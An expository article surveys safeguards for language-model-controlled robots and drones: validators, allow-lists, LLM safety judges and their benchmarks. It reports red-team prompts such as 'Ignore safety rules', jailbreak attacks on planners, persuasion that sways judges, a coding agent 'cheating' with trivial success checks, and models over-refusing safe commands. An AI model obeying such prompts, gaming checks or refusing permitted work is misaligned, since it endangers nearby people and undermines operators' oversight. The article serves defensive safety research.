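In simulation, software measures whether the hand is holding an object, but on the real robot, the model infers this from its observations. The system records the answer as coming from the model. If the answer is wrong, the planner may approve a path for carrying an object that the robot has already dropped.

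### ROSClaw

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, connected OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, to robots that use ROS 2. They define the boundary between model and robot as a "contract" with four parts:

- A tool list gives every model the same eight tools. These publish a message, read one, call a service, start a longer action such as navigation, read a setting, change a setting, list what the robot offers, and fetch a camera image.
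- An observation format presents the robot's state in the same way to every model. For models without vision, a second model can turn each camera image into a text description.
- A validator allows or blocks each proposed call.
- An audit log records what the model observed, what it proposed, the decision, the reason and the outcome, including for blocked calls.

The researchers write the validator as

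(d, r) = V(u; P, M)

where u is the proposed call, P the safety policy, M the robot's capabilities, d the decision to allow or block, and r the reason. A blocked model receives r and can try something else.

A tool that can publish any message can reach almost any part of a ROS 2 robot, so the allow-list restricts what each of the eight tools may access. On the TurtleBot3, the model could publish only speed commands, start only the navigation action, and read the position, laser and camera data. Cardenas and colleagues disabled service calls and all changes to settings, so the model couldn't raise its own speed limit.

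The validator blocked direct speed commands above 1 metre per second or 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second. An optional guard blocked forward motion when the laser detected something within 0.35 metres. A separate stop command could halt the robot whatever the model did. The speed check did not cover navigation goals. For those, the robot's own navigation software chose the speed and route. Cardenas and colleagues say that avoiding collisions needs further layers.

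Four models from early 2026 were tested on the TurtleBot3, the Unitree Go2 robot dog and the Unitree G1 humanoid. Ten requests pushed the models to break the rules, such as "Ignore safety rules". Each model received each request ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on each of the other robots. The percentages are the share of requests after which the validator blocked at least one call.

| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Blocked calls per request, TurtleBot3 | Median speed requested when over the limit, TurtleBot3 |
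| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

The highest rate on the TurtleBot3 was 4.8 times the lowest. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be chance, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, swapping one model for another behind the same sandbox could give the validator several times as many commands to block.

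These rates measure how often a model under pressure proposed something the policy forbade, not how often it proposed something dangerous. Driving towards a person at 0.9 metres per second was within the speed limit, while an attempt to change a harmless setting counted as a violation. The rates were higher for the dog and the humanoid. Cardenas and colleagues attribute this to those robots' larger range of functions, which gave the models more ways to break the rules.

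Some violations probably occurred because the model had not been given the limits. Including them in its instructions is an easy way to reduce the number of violations the validator has to catch. When the researchers removed the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's instructions but still enforced them, its violation rate rose from 9 to 12 per cent. In ROSA, a comparable system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adding the limits to the instructions cut the same model's violation rate from 22 to 14 per cent.

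Cardenas and colleagues also report that the validator intercepted 100 per cent of forbidden actions. But they counted only actions that the validator blocked, so a harmful command that the policy had failed to forbid would not have lowered the score.

In ordinary tasks, models sometimes kept resending a command that ROSClaw had blocked. These loops made up 31 per cent of Llama 4's failures and 4 per cent of Claude's, and ROSClaw had no automatic way to break them.

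### Networks and sessions

TAMPAgent's firewall lets the container reach only the gateway on the local network, not the robot or its cameras. It leaves the public internet open because the model runs in the cloud. Code in the container could still send camera images to a stranger or download new instructions. A stricter rule would allow connections only to the model provider's addresses. DroneServer, a system for commanding drones through a language model, uses a private network, which keeps outsiders away from the vehicle's controls.

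The gateway also removes any login details the model supplies and attaches a fixed identity of its own, so the model can't pose as the operator. When no test is running on the real robot, the gateway refuses every request that would change anything, except a request to stop the robot.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes RoBridge, a similar gateway for a chemistry robot. Every remote user has a personal key, so the records show which person was responsible, not just which program. RoBridge's main safeguard is to treat the robot as always being in one of nine phases, because a request that makes sense in one phase may be wrong in another. The human technician uses a dialog on the robot computer's desktop, which a remote agent can't reach over the network.

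Keys and identities establish where a command came from, but they do not protect against prompt injection, because a model following injected instructions still sends its commands through an authenticated session.

### Physical enclosures

A physical barrier still works when the software has a bug. Drone researchers fly their drones in netted cages for this reason, and Cardenas and colleagues kept their robot dog in a bounded area when it moved near a volunteer. An arm fixed to a table is already limited to the area within its reach.

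An allow-list is a less reliable boundary than it looks, because a model can combine permitted functions to do something that none of them does alone. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a tabletop arm and asked it to throw objects at a target. The interface had no throwing function and only let the model move the arm and open and close the gripper. The model swung the arm, opened the gripper in mid-swing and succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. An object that leaves the gripper horizontally at 3 metres per second, 1 metre above the floor, lands about 1.4 metres away. An enclosure therefore has to allow for whatever the robot can throw or knock over, and someone reviewing an allow-list has to consider what the functions can do in combination.

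### Open tools or tested skills

Designers also have to decide how much each permitted function does. With open tools, the model combines general functions, such as "move the gripper to this point", into new behaviour. With a skill library, it chooses among complete behaviours that someone has already tested.

*OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill library for the Unitree Go2. A language model drafts new skills, but each must pass a code review and a test in simulation before it enters the library. Its code is then fixed. During operation, other software first removes skills that don't suit the terrain or the robot's state. The model then chooses from the remaining skills and sets values such as speed or distance within ranges the library defines.

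The researchers measured only how quickly OpenGo responded, so their experiments don't show how many faults the review or the limits prevented. They report slow responses and visible gaps between skills, and the library so far contains only basic actions. One action they demonstrated is a backflip, which is dangerous beside a child even if it works perfectly in an empty simulator.

For drones, the sandbox is a small set of verified flight manoeuvres. The model picks one at a time, and a conventional planner finds a path around obstacles. The planner is essential because without it, a drone carrying out a well-tested "fly forward" manoeuvre will hit any tree in its way.

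Whether a library of ready-made skills helps a robot seems to depend on the model. In *GaP*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), models connect skills from a library of 51 into a flow chart that the robot follows. This worked well with a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but success fell to zero when a single model wrote plain Python instead. Jia and colleagues found the opposite with the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 23 of 25 assembly and block-building trials when it could look at the scene and rewrite its code throughout the task. GaP, using the same model, succeeded in none. Jia and colleagues were comparing their own system with a version of GaP they had adapted to a different robot, so the gap may exaggerate GaP's weakness.

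In TAMPAgent, the language model writes its own scripts, but trusted tools must certify each motion. It succeeded in 77.2 per cent of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 57.2 per cent when the same model wrote scripts without the planner, using the same sandbox and robot. The checks alone don't explain the difference, because the planner also helped the model organise its work. Still, the result shows that a model can be given less freedom without becoming less useful.

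### Rehearsal in simulation

A sandbox can also hold back a plan until it works in a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. GaP does this by creating many versions of the scene with objects in different positions, running the plan in all of them and returning the failures to the model for correction. It rejects any revision that does worse on 100 new scenes. In a task that involved making popcorn on a stove, this process raised the success rate in simulation from 33 to 94 per cent. The final plan worked in 18 of 20 trials on a real arm. One failure came from a calculation of joint angles and the other from small position errors that added up to a missed grasp.

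Rehearsal took up to 150 minutes for this task. That is acceptable for a factory job that a robot will repeat for months, but too long for a robot dog responding to a new request. GaP also requires engineers to know the layout of the workspace and have 3D models of the objects. Chen and colleagues warn that coding agents may "cheat" by inventing trivial measures of success, so GaP separates writing a plan from testing it.

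HexaShell offers a quicker check, a "dry run" of a single motion. It reports whether the arm can reach the target, what path it would take, and how close it would come to the other arm or to objects. The check accounts only for objects the robot has measured.

No published study seems to have directly measured what share of dangerous faults rehearsal catches. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues' tests of ASPIRE, a system that refines robot programs in simulation and then reuses them.

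| Task | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 |

The programs had a perfect score in simulation, and the researchers refined them on the real robot before the final trials, but the simulation score was still a poor guide to how they performed in those trials. The failures were unfinished tasks, not accidents, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the fixed programs couldn't adapt when objects moved or an action went wrong.

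Friction is one reason. An object on a tray starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the coefficient of friction. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.5 but the real value is 0.3, a simulated cup stays put up to about 27 degrees, while the real one slides at about 17. A plan that tilts the tray to 20 degrees then passes the rehearsal and drops the real cup. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) shows that such contact errors can also distort rankings of robot-control models. Of five models tested, the one that a popular simulator ranked first came fourth on a real robot. The correlation between the simulated and real rankings was 0.40, and it rose to 0.97 after the researchers repaired the simulator's handling of contact.

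Engineers can fit a simulated copy of the workspace to the real one. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent replays recorded robot movements in the simulator and adjusts object positions and contact settings until the result matches the camera images. This method can correct only for contacts that occurred in the recordings.

Rehearsing in a simulator also fails to reveal sensing errors if the simulator supplies perfect positions. *CoEnv* (2026) describes a real cube that slipped off a stack because its position differed slightly from the simulated one. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reports no collisions among as many as 30 simulated drones, but its software had the exact position of each drone. The paper lists sensor noise, lost messages and weather among the difficulties that real flights will add. If the position estimates for two drones are each off by 20 centimetres, the drones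 may be 40 centimetres closer together than the software calculates.

People are even harder to simulate, because they keep moving after the simulation ends. Testers also can't include events that nobody has imagined. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed the path. The drone began following the dog and crashed into a tree. Their system generates test scenarios from reports of real incidents, and a person then reviews the scenarios. It should therefore be better at reproducing past incidents than at predicting new kinds.

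Rehearsal in a sandbox is most useful for rejecting plans that could never work. A plan that passes still needs a check against live sensor readings when the robot moves.

### A second path to the motors

A sandbox can't make the functions it permits harmless. A validator has to decide whether a particular "walk forward" command is acceptable, and some validators do this by judging what the command means in its setting.

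A sandbox controls only the commands that pass through it. ROSClaw's speed limit, for instance, doesn't apply to speed commands that another program on the same network sends to the robot.

Clark reports in *Import AI 408* that the German security firm Think Awesome found an undocumented remote-access tunnel on the Unitree Go1, an older robot dog than the Go2. Anyone with the right key could control any dog on the tunnel network, look through its cameras and log in to its onboard computer. Clark found it unclear whether the tunnel had a sinister purpose or was left over from some ordinary use.

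If the robot inspecting the warehouse door had been a Go1, even a perfect sandbox around the language model would not have closed this path, because the tunnel ended inside the robot, beyond the container, the gateway and the allow-list. An intruder could have controlled the robot without sending the model anything, and the harness's log would have shown nothing unusual.

Clark doesn't mention a fix by Unitree, and it is unclear whether the tunnel is closed on every Go1 still in use. Owners can protect against an open tunnel by putting a firewall around the robot as well as the model, and blocking all outgoing connections the robot doesn't need. Moving the validator into the onboard controller would also apply its limits to remote driving commands. But a person who can log in to the robot's computer may be able to change those limits, unless the controller runs on separate hardware that the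 login can't reach.

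## Controlled tests of command validators on ground robots

A fixed speed limit, like the one in ROSClaw, is one of the simplest validators. Since 2025, researchers have built validators that also account for nearby obstacles, the layout of a building or the contents of a flask, and have tested robots with and without these validators. Nearly all of these tests ran in simulation, and most used GPT-4o to control the robot.

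A useful test measures false refusals as well as the share of unsafe commands that get through. A validator that refuses everything would block every unsafe command, but the robot would be useless.

### Checking the distance ahead

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, built a validator that used only geometry. Their robot accepted commands to move a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or stop. The validator checked only move commands, because the researchers considered turning and stopping inherently safe.

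Before each move, a lidar measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction. The move may go ahead if

l(θ) − |d| ≥ s for every angle θ from −r to r

where l(θ) is the lidar distance at angle θ from straight ahead, d is the length of the move, s is the clearance the robot must keep, and r is how far to each side the validator looks. If any direction fails, the system asks the model for another command and includes information about the failure. After three failed retries it ends the mission.

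Suppose the move is 1 metre, the clearance is 0.3 metres and the validator checks 30 degrees to each side. It refuses the move if a wall is 1.2 metres ahead, because the robot would stop only 0.2 metres from it. It also refuses if a chair leg is 1.2 metres away at 30 degrees, although the centre of the robot would pass 0.6 metres from it. A chair leg 0.4 metres away at 35 degrees is outside the arc, so the validator does not check it, and a robot 0.5 metres wide would hit it. Widening the arc would catch this chair leg but cause more false refusals.

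Zhang and colleagues tested the validator as part of a larger defence, in which they also told the model to be suspicious of instructions and kept a record of earlier commands. The baseline was GPT-4o without these protections. In the simulator, the robot had 100 seconds to find and approach a red can, sometimes with footballs or other robots in the way. When the researchers replaced half of the operator's instructions with malicious ones, the unprotected robot completed no runs among stationary footballs or moving robots, while the protected robot completed some in both settings.

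The paper's headline improvement of 325 per cent is an average of relative changes in several scores, not a reduction in accidents. One of those scores, the share of attacks the model recognised among moving robots, rose from 0.02 to 0.44, a relative change of 2,100 per cent. The study does not report separate collision or false refusal rates for the geometric rule.

In a second simulated test, the model with the full defence detected only about a third of the malicious instructions. Geometric checks can stop some of the rest, but they cannot detect an instruction that sends the robot safely to the wrong place. The protected robot scored 0.50 against openly harmful instructions and 0.23 against instructions that diverted it from its goal, where 1 means that every run succeeded.

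Without the defence, the system took 4.7 seconds per response when nobody was attacking it and about 5.6 seconds under attack. With the defence, it took 6.6 to 7.1 seconds under attack, so three retries could use 20 of the robot's 100 seconds. On a real Pioneer robot, in a laboratory with foam blocks as obstacles, the defence added less than 0.1 seconds per response.

### RoboGuard and the current scene

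RoboGuard works out what a set of written rules forbids in the robot's surroundings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

As the robot explores, its mapping software builds a graph of places and objects, with links that show which places connect. A language model called the "root of trust" reads this graph, the rules and a list of the robot's functions. It never receives the operator's request. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes constraints in temporal logic. If the map includes a construction area, for example, it might write

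G ¬goto(construction_area_1)

which means that the robot must never go there.

From that point RoboGuard uses ordinary code. It converts the planner's proposed actions into the same notation and checks them one by one against the combined constraints. A plan that satisfies every constraint goes to the robot unchanged. Otherwise the code replaces it with a plan that does. In the published algorithm, the replacement is just the constraints, so the robot obeys them but may not finish the job.

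The test set had seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, each phrased in ten ways. The researchers ran these 70 prompts in three simulated settings based on maps of real buildings and grounds. When they used an automated attack on the planner, the robot without RoboGuard accepted 92.3 per cent of the harmful requests. With RoboGuard, 2.3 per cent got through. The rate rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker could also read RoboGuard's map, constraints and reasoning.

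In the office building, attacks succeeded 12.8 per cent of the time without the reasoning step and 4.3 per cent with it. The remaining failures came from rules about the order of events and from objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which could be a tool or a weapon.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tried 35 harmful requests on a real Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot about the size of a large suitcase. Under attack, all 35 succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it. One request was to find a person and drive into them. There was nobody on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot look around. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

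RoboGuard refused none of the ten safe tasks in simulation or on the Jackal. But with only ten tasks, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Each check takes one model query. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later measured a delay of 7.6 seconds per household task.

### SafeGate before and during a task

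RoboGuard can only allow or replace a plan. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, can also ask a person for missing information. Its approach draws on two international standards, ISO 12100 on the safety of machinery and ISO 13482 on personal care robots, but it does not certify that a robot complies with them. ISO 12100 separates a hazard, such as a hot surface, from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it.

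A language model first lists what could go wrong. It starts with the task alone, then adds the surroundings, then what is known about the person the robot is serving. At each level the list covers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that remain after the robot has finished. The model also lists important missing facts.

SafeGate then matches each hazard to a library of templates that people have written. A template states the conditions that prevent a particular hazard. Fixed code makes the decision:

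- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as when someone orders the robot to throw a knife at a person, SafeGate rejects the command.
- If a critical fact is missing, or it is unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable, SafeGate asks a person.
- If no template fits a hazard, the command waits until someone adds one.
- Otherwise, SafeGate authorises the command.

For an authorised command, the matching templates form a "task safety contract" of conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the task. Before the robot moves, SafeGate simulates the plan step by step and checks it against this contract. It repeats the checks before and after each real action. The planner cannot restart a task that SafeGate has halted.

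Obi and colleagues wrote 230 commands for the main test, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8 per cent of the safe ones. Plain GPT-4o, one of the baselines, also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8 per cent of the safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, accepted 12 per cent of the safe ones. Both baselines mostly asked for clarification, even about ordinary commands such as fetching a towel from a shelf.

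The remaining commands were ambiguous, so the right response was to ask for clarification. SafeGate did so for only 28.3 per cent of them, compared with 91.3 per cent for plain GPT-4o. SafeGate had a low rate of false refusals, but it usually made a decision on ambiguous commands without asking.

The 230-command test covered only the stages up to the decision to accept, reject or ask. Obi and colleagues also tried the contract and run-time checks on a real robot, but they describe those results in words and report neither a failure rate nor a delay. The hazard analysis needs a language model, so the robot probably pauses for several seconds before each task.

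### Laboratory rules as run-time guards

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) converts laboratories' existing written safety rules into checks on a robot's actions. A trained language model turns each rule into a short record of the type of rule, the substances involved, the actions it covers, the condition to check, the severity, and what to do about a violation. Ordinary software then compiles the record into a guard that can pass, change or block an action.

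One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, because together they release toxic chlorine gas. The guard built from this rule covers pouring, transferring and mixing. If a robot holding hydrochloric acid is about to pour it into a flask, the guard looks up what the flask contains and blocks the action if it contains sodium hypochlorite. A geometric validator would allow the pour as long as the path to the flask was clear.

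The simulator always has an accurate record of what is in each flask. In a real laboratory, someone might have mislabelled a flask or forgotten to record the last transfer, and the guard would then allow the reaction it was built to prevent.

Yang and colleagues tested guards that a small model wrote from rules whose sources it had not seen in training. Compared with guards the same model wrote before training, the rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, and false interventions fell from 11.3 to 6.2 per cent. This comparison measures the benefit of translating rules into guards more accurately, but it does not show how much safer a robot is with LabGuard than with no guard.

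In a separate test that replayed 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, the system caught 7 of the unsafe scenarios with no guards and 41 with LabGuard. Perfect translations of the rules would have caught 54. The other 16 involved dangers for which LabGuard had no type of guard, such as reactions that give off heat.

On routine simulated tasks, the guards intervened less than 0.5 per cent of the time. In a pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the average run took 27.4 seconds with the full system and 24.1 without it. The robot's controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations, not a language model, although the guards could check commands from either.

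### One request, three validators

Obi and colleagues discuss the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". Suppose nobody has said what is in the bottle, a chair stands in the hallway, and the shortest route crosses an off-limits room.

The geometric validator receives this request as a series of moves. It rejects the move that would end too close to the chair, so the model has to find another route. It lets the robot cross the forbidden room and would also let it deliver drain cleaner to a child.

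RoboGuard keeps the robot out of a forbidden room if the map labels that room as hazardous or private. It is unlikely to write a constraint about an object labeled only "bottle". In simulation tests by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard accepted 28 of 30 hazardous household commands, including all ten in which an important fact was missing.

SafeGate should list the contents of the bottle and the identity of the recipient as unknown, and ask about them. If told that the bottle contains water and the recipient is an adult, it authorises the task. It may still miss the chair, because it works from a description of the scene, not lidar distances.

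Going by their designs, the three validators would handle the dangers in this task as follows.

| Danger | Geometric validator | RoboGuard | SafeGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chair in the hallway | Refuses the move if the lidar detects the chair | Misses it, since its constraints are about named places and objects | Detects it only if the scene description includes it |
| A room that is off limits | Misses it | Blocks it if the map labels the room | Blocks it if the hazard analysis lists the room |
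| Unknown contents of the bottle | Misses them | Probably misses them | Asks a person |
| A child running into the hallway during a move | Responds at the next move | Responds when the map and plan next change | Responds after the current action |
| An order from someone with no right to give it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

All three validators work between actions. A 2-metre move at 0.5 metres per second takes four seconds, and a child can cross a hallway in less time. A faster safeguard, such as a control barrier function running in the onboard controller, has to act during the move.

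*AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses the last danger in the table, commands that break no safety rule but that nobody authorised, such as delivering a parcel to the wrong person. In preliminary tests, it rejected every unauthorised action the models proposed.

### Language models as safety judges

The bottle request raises the question of whether to use one language model to judge another's commands. Researchers disagree on this. The argument in favor is that a judge can take the whole situation into account. In an example from *SAFEMIND* (2025), a robot is told to turn on a microwave that has a cat inside. A filter that reads only the request would pass it, because the order is harmless in itself. The paper also calls fixed rules infeasible for checking open-ended instructions, because everyday language varies too much to translate reliably into logic. It uses GPT-4 to score the robots in its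 own tests.

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of the two approaches. They tested six safeguards on the same simulated household robot, controlled by GPT-4o, and gave it 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks. The table shows how often attacks led to a harmful outcome, averaged over five kinds of attack, and how much time the safeguard itself used on each safe task.

| Safeguard | How it decides | Harmful outcomes under attack | Time per safe task |
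| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 47.7% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check each action | 35.6% | About 0 s |
| RoboGuard | A language model writes constraints and fixed code enforces them | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A model trained to classify content reads the request | 20.1% | Less than 1 s |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the request | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model writes checks for each action | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

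Fixed rules were the fastest and stopped the fewest attacks. RoboSafe stopped the most, but it also blocked 91 per cent of the safe tasks, so its score is weak evidence that it can tell dangerous tasks from ordinary ones. MADRA's result is better evidence that judgement by language models can help, though MADRA adds a delay of nearly ten seconds.

The objection to a judge is that it may make the same mistakes as the controller. If both are copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o lacks the information that two chemicals react, the controller will propose mixing them and the judge will approve. Using a different model as the judge should help. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested four judges on mistakes in household task plans. Almost all the steps DeepSeek-R1 flagged were real errors, but it found only 62 to 68 per cent of the errors. GPT o4-mini found 90 per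 cent when it judged plans from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 gave the best overall results whichever model had written the plan, so choosing a good judge may matter as much as choosing a different one. Most of the mistakes were not dangerous, and the study doesn't show how often a controller and judge overlook the same hazard.

Text or images that mislead the controller can also mislead the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that attackers can manipulate judges into favourable verdicts. In one experiment it cites, an apologetic tone alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. These judges were scoring text, which a robot's judge also reads.

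When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as its plan, the share of unsafe tasks it failed to stop rose from 44 to 66 per cent. For a second classifier, EMBGuard, the share rose from 38 to 66 per cent. One explanation is that most of each image showed an ordinary kitchen or living room, which made the request seem harmless. The image also reduced false refusals, from 22 to 12 per cent for Llama Guard and from 31 to 19 per cent for EMBGuard. Both are small, specialised models, and a current general model might make better use of the image.

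A language model may apply safety rules inconsistently even when it knows them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) had four models apply a humanoid's safety rules themselves in 100-turn conversations. Over five conversations with the full history available, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, GPT-4o mini broke them 19 times, and a small model running locally broke them 156 times. GPT-4o mini also kept refusing commands because of an earlier camera disconnection, even after someone reconnected the camera. A fixed rule based on the camera's current status would have avoided that mistake.

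### Keeping the judge away from the request

RoboGuard addresses these objections by hiding the operator's request from the judge and leaving enforcement to ordinary code. An attacker who has talked the planner into something harmful then has no direct way to send messages to the judge, and can't use persuasion to change what the code does.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) use a related precaution in RuleGraph, the system described in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. The planner explains how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge that checks the plan never receives the explanation, so a persuasive argument can't get an unsafe plan approved.

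*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides some support for this from medicine. Ghafouri put errors into 416 records of AI agents working with patient files and asked six language models to find them. The judges did no better overall when they could read the agent's reasoning, and their detection rate for misreported clinical values fell by 18 percentage points. Clinical evidence did help, and judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record caught 97 per cent of the errors. This suggests giving a robot's judge sensor data and withholding the controller's explanations, though nobody seems to have tested exactly that comparison on a robot.

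*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes a simpler argument for enforcement by code. A correct checker works however often the language model is wrong, because it checks whatever the model produces. In the paper's example, a robot stacks blocks, and a program checks every plan from GPT-4 against the rules of the task, which are complete and known in advance. But in a kitchen, a language model has to write the rules, and the code will enforce them even if they are wrong.

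Taheri and colleagues found that every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests did so because RoboGuard's language model had written a wrong or incomplete constraint. In one case, the danger was an oven left on with its door open, and the constraint forbade the robot to turn the oven *off*. In another, someone wanted the robot to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its socket and put it on a closet shelf. RoboGuard forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and then required the robot to leave it on the shelf.

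Even with the request hidden, RoboGuard's judge can be misled by the scene, because it reads a map built from the robot's own sensors. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would lead to safety failures. SafeGate is more exposed because its hazard analysis reads the operator's command. Its decision code then authorises any command for which the analysis lists no serious problem, so a dangerous command passes if the model overlooks the hazard.

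The best evidence for isolation comes from RoboGuard's own tests, in which attacks succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time when attackers could read its internal state. It is less clear that isolation works better than a well-designed judge. On the same 70 harmful behaviours, Taheri and colleagues tested a simple loop in which GPT-4o wrote a plan, judged it and revised it. Attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time against this loop and 5.7 per cent of the time against RoboGuard, a difference of one attack. When attackers could adapt, the rates were 5.7 per cent for the loop and 10 per cent for RoboGuard.

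RuleGraph let no attacks through in either test. It and the systems it outperformed all use GPT-4o, so its advantage did not come from a different model. It checks the request, the goal and the plan separately, so a later check can catch an earlier mistake. When the researchers merged its planning stages into one that handled all the rules together, 2 of 97 attacks in another test succeeded. More checks require more model calls, and the researchers do not report how long these take.

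### False refusals

A robot that keeps refusing safe commands gives its owner a reason to turn the validator off. False refusals are likely to outnumber correct ones in normal use, since most requests are harmless. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 commands, of which 10 are unsafe, and SafeGate performs as it did in its test. It would stop all 10 unsafe commands but also reject or question about 72 safe ones, so almost nine in ten of its interventions would be unnecessary.

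The other validators vary widely in how often they block safe commands. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 2.7 per cent of safe tasks when it read only the request, and AgentSpec blocked 3.4 per cent. RoboGuard refused 25.3 per cent of safe commands in tests by Obi and colleagues, though it had refused none of the ten safe commands in its designers' own tests.

How much a false refusal matters depends on what happens next. Answering SafeGate's question about a bottle takes the operator a few seconds. When the geometric validator refuses a command, the model must be called again, and three failed retries end the mission. A refusal can also create a hazard, for example if the validator halts a robot that is carrying a hot pan.

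Many real requests mix safe and unsafe parts, and it is wrong to accept or reject these requests whole. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long instructions, most of which hid one dangerous step among ordinary chores. The correct response was to do the chores and skip the dangerous step. RoboGuard handled 16.5 per cent of the instructions correctly and SafePlan, an earlier validator, 19.6 per cent. When they failed, they either accepted the whole instruction or dropped the chores along with the dangerous step. RuleGraph handled 83.5 per cent correctly and also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set of safe instructions.

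### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

RoboGuard is the only one of these validators that several groups have tested, and its results depend heavily on who ran the test.

| Tested by | Test set | Harmful cases that RoboGuard let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | 70 prompts in three simulated settings | 2.3%, or 5.2% with adaptive attackers |
| Taheri and colleagues | The same 70 behaviours | 5.7%, or 10% with adaptive attackers |
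| Taheri and colleagues | 97 long household instructions | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 household tasks under five attacks | 23.9% |
| Obi and colleagues | 100 unsafe commands | 39% |

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. RoboGuard's designers tested it on a robot that drives around and inspects things, with three rules suited to that work. Household tasks involve more varied dangers, including ovens, knives and medicines. The percentages also measure slightly different things, since Wang and colleagues counted harmful outcomes in the simulator while Obi and colleagues counted accepted commands.

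The testers' interests may explain some of the remaining differences in results. RoboGuard did best in the test by Ravichandran and colleagues, who designed it. In the tests by teams led by Taheri and Obi, each team's own rival system came first. A team naturally writes test cases for the problems it has been trying to solve, and it knows its own system's settings better than a competitor's. Wang and colleagues had no system of their own in the comparison, so their figure is the most useful for choosing between existing validators.

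Few of the tests involved attackers who adapted to the validator. Ravichandran and colleagues ran such tests, as did Taheri and colleagues, and the attack success rate rose for every system except RuleGraph. Wang and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to the particular safeguard, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than their table suggests. RuleGraph stopped all 70 adaptive attacks, but that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

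The scoring has weaknesses too. For some tasks, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether the task had ended in harm. A language model that scores a test can make the same mistakes as one that guards a robot. Taheri and colleagues had people check every label.

The tasks were also scripted. A researcher decided in advance what the danger was, put it in the scene and wrote down the correct answer. This makes it possible to calculate a rate, but it leaves out hazards nobody thought of and doesn't measure how often dangerous requests come up in a real home or warehouse. Current models would also make different mistakes from GPT-4o and might respond differently to a refusal.

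Evidence from physical robots is the scarcest, consisting mainly of tests with 35 harmful and 10 safe requests on the Jackal, the Pioneer trials in one room with stationary obstacles, and SafeGate's trials, for which no rates were published. If a validator takes seven seconds to respond, a real robot may be on a slope, in someone's way or holding something hot while it waits, whereas the same delay can have no consequences in a simulation.

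## Flight trials of drones commanded by language models

DroneServer, a control interface from the University of California, Irvine, has probably had more trials than any other safeguard for drones commanded by language models. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports 1,037 scored trials, only 27 of them with real aircraft. The others ran autopilot software with a simulated drone, so they are good evidence about the models' commands and the server's checks, but weak evidence about the effects of wind, vibration and faulty sensors.

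### The checks on each command

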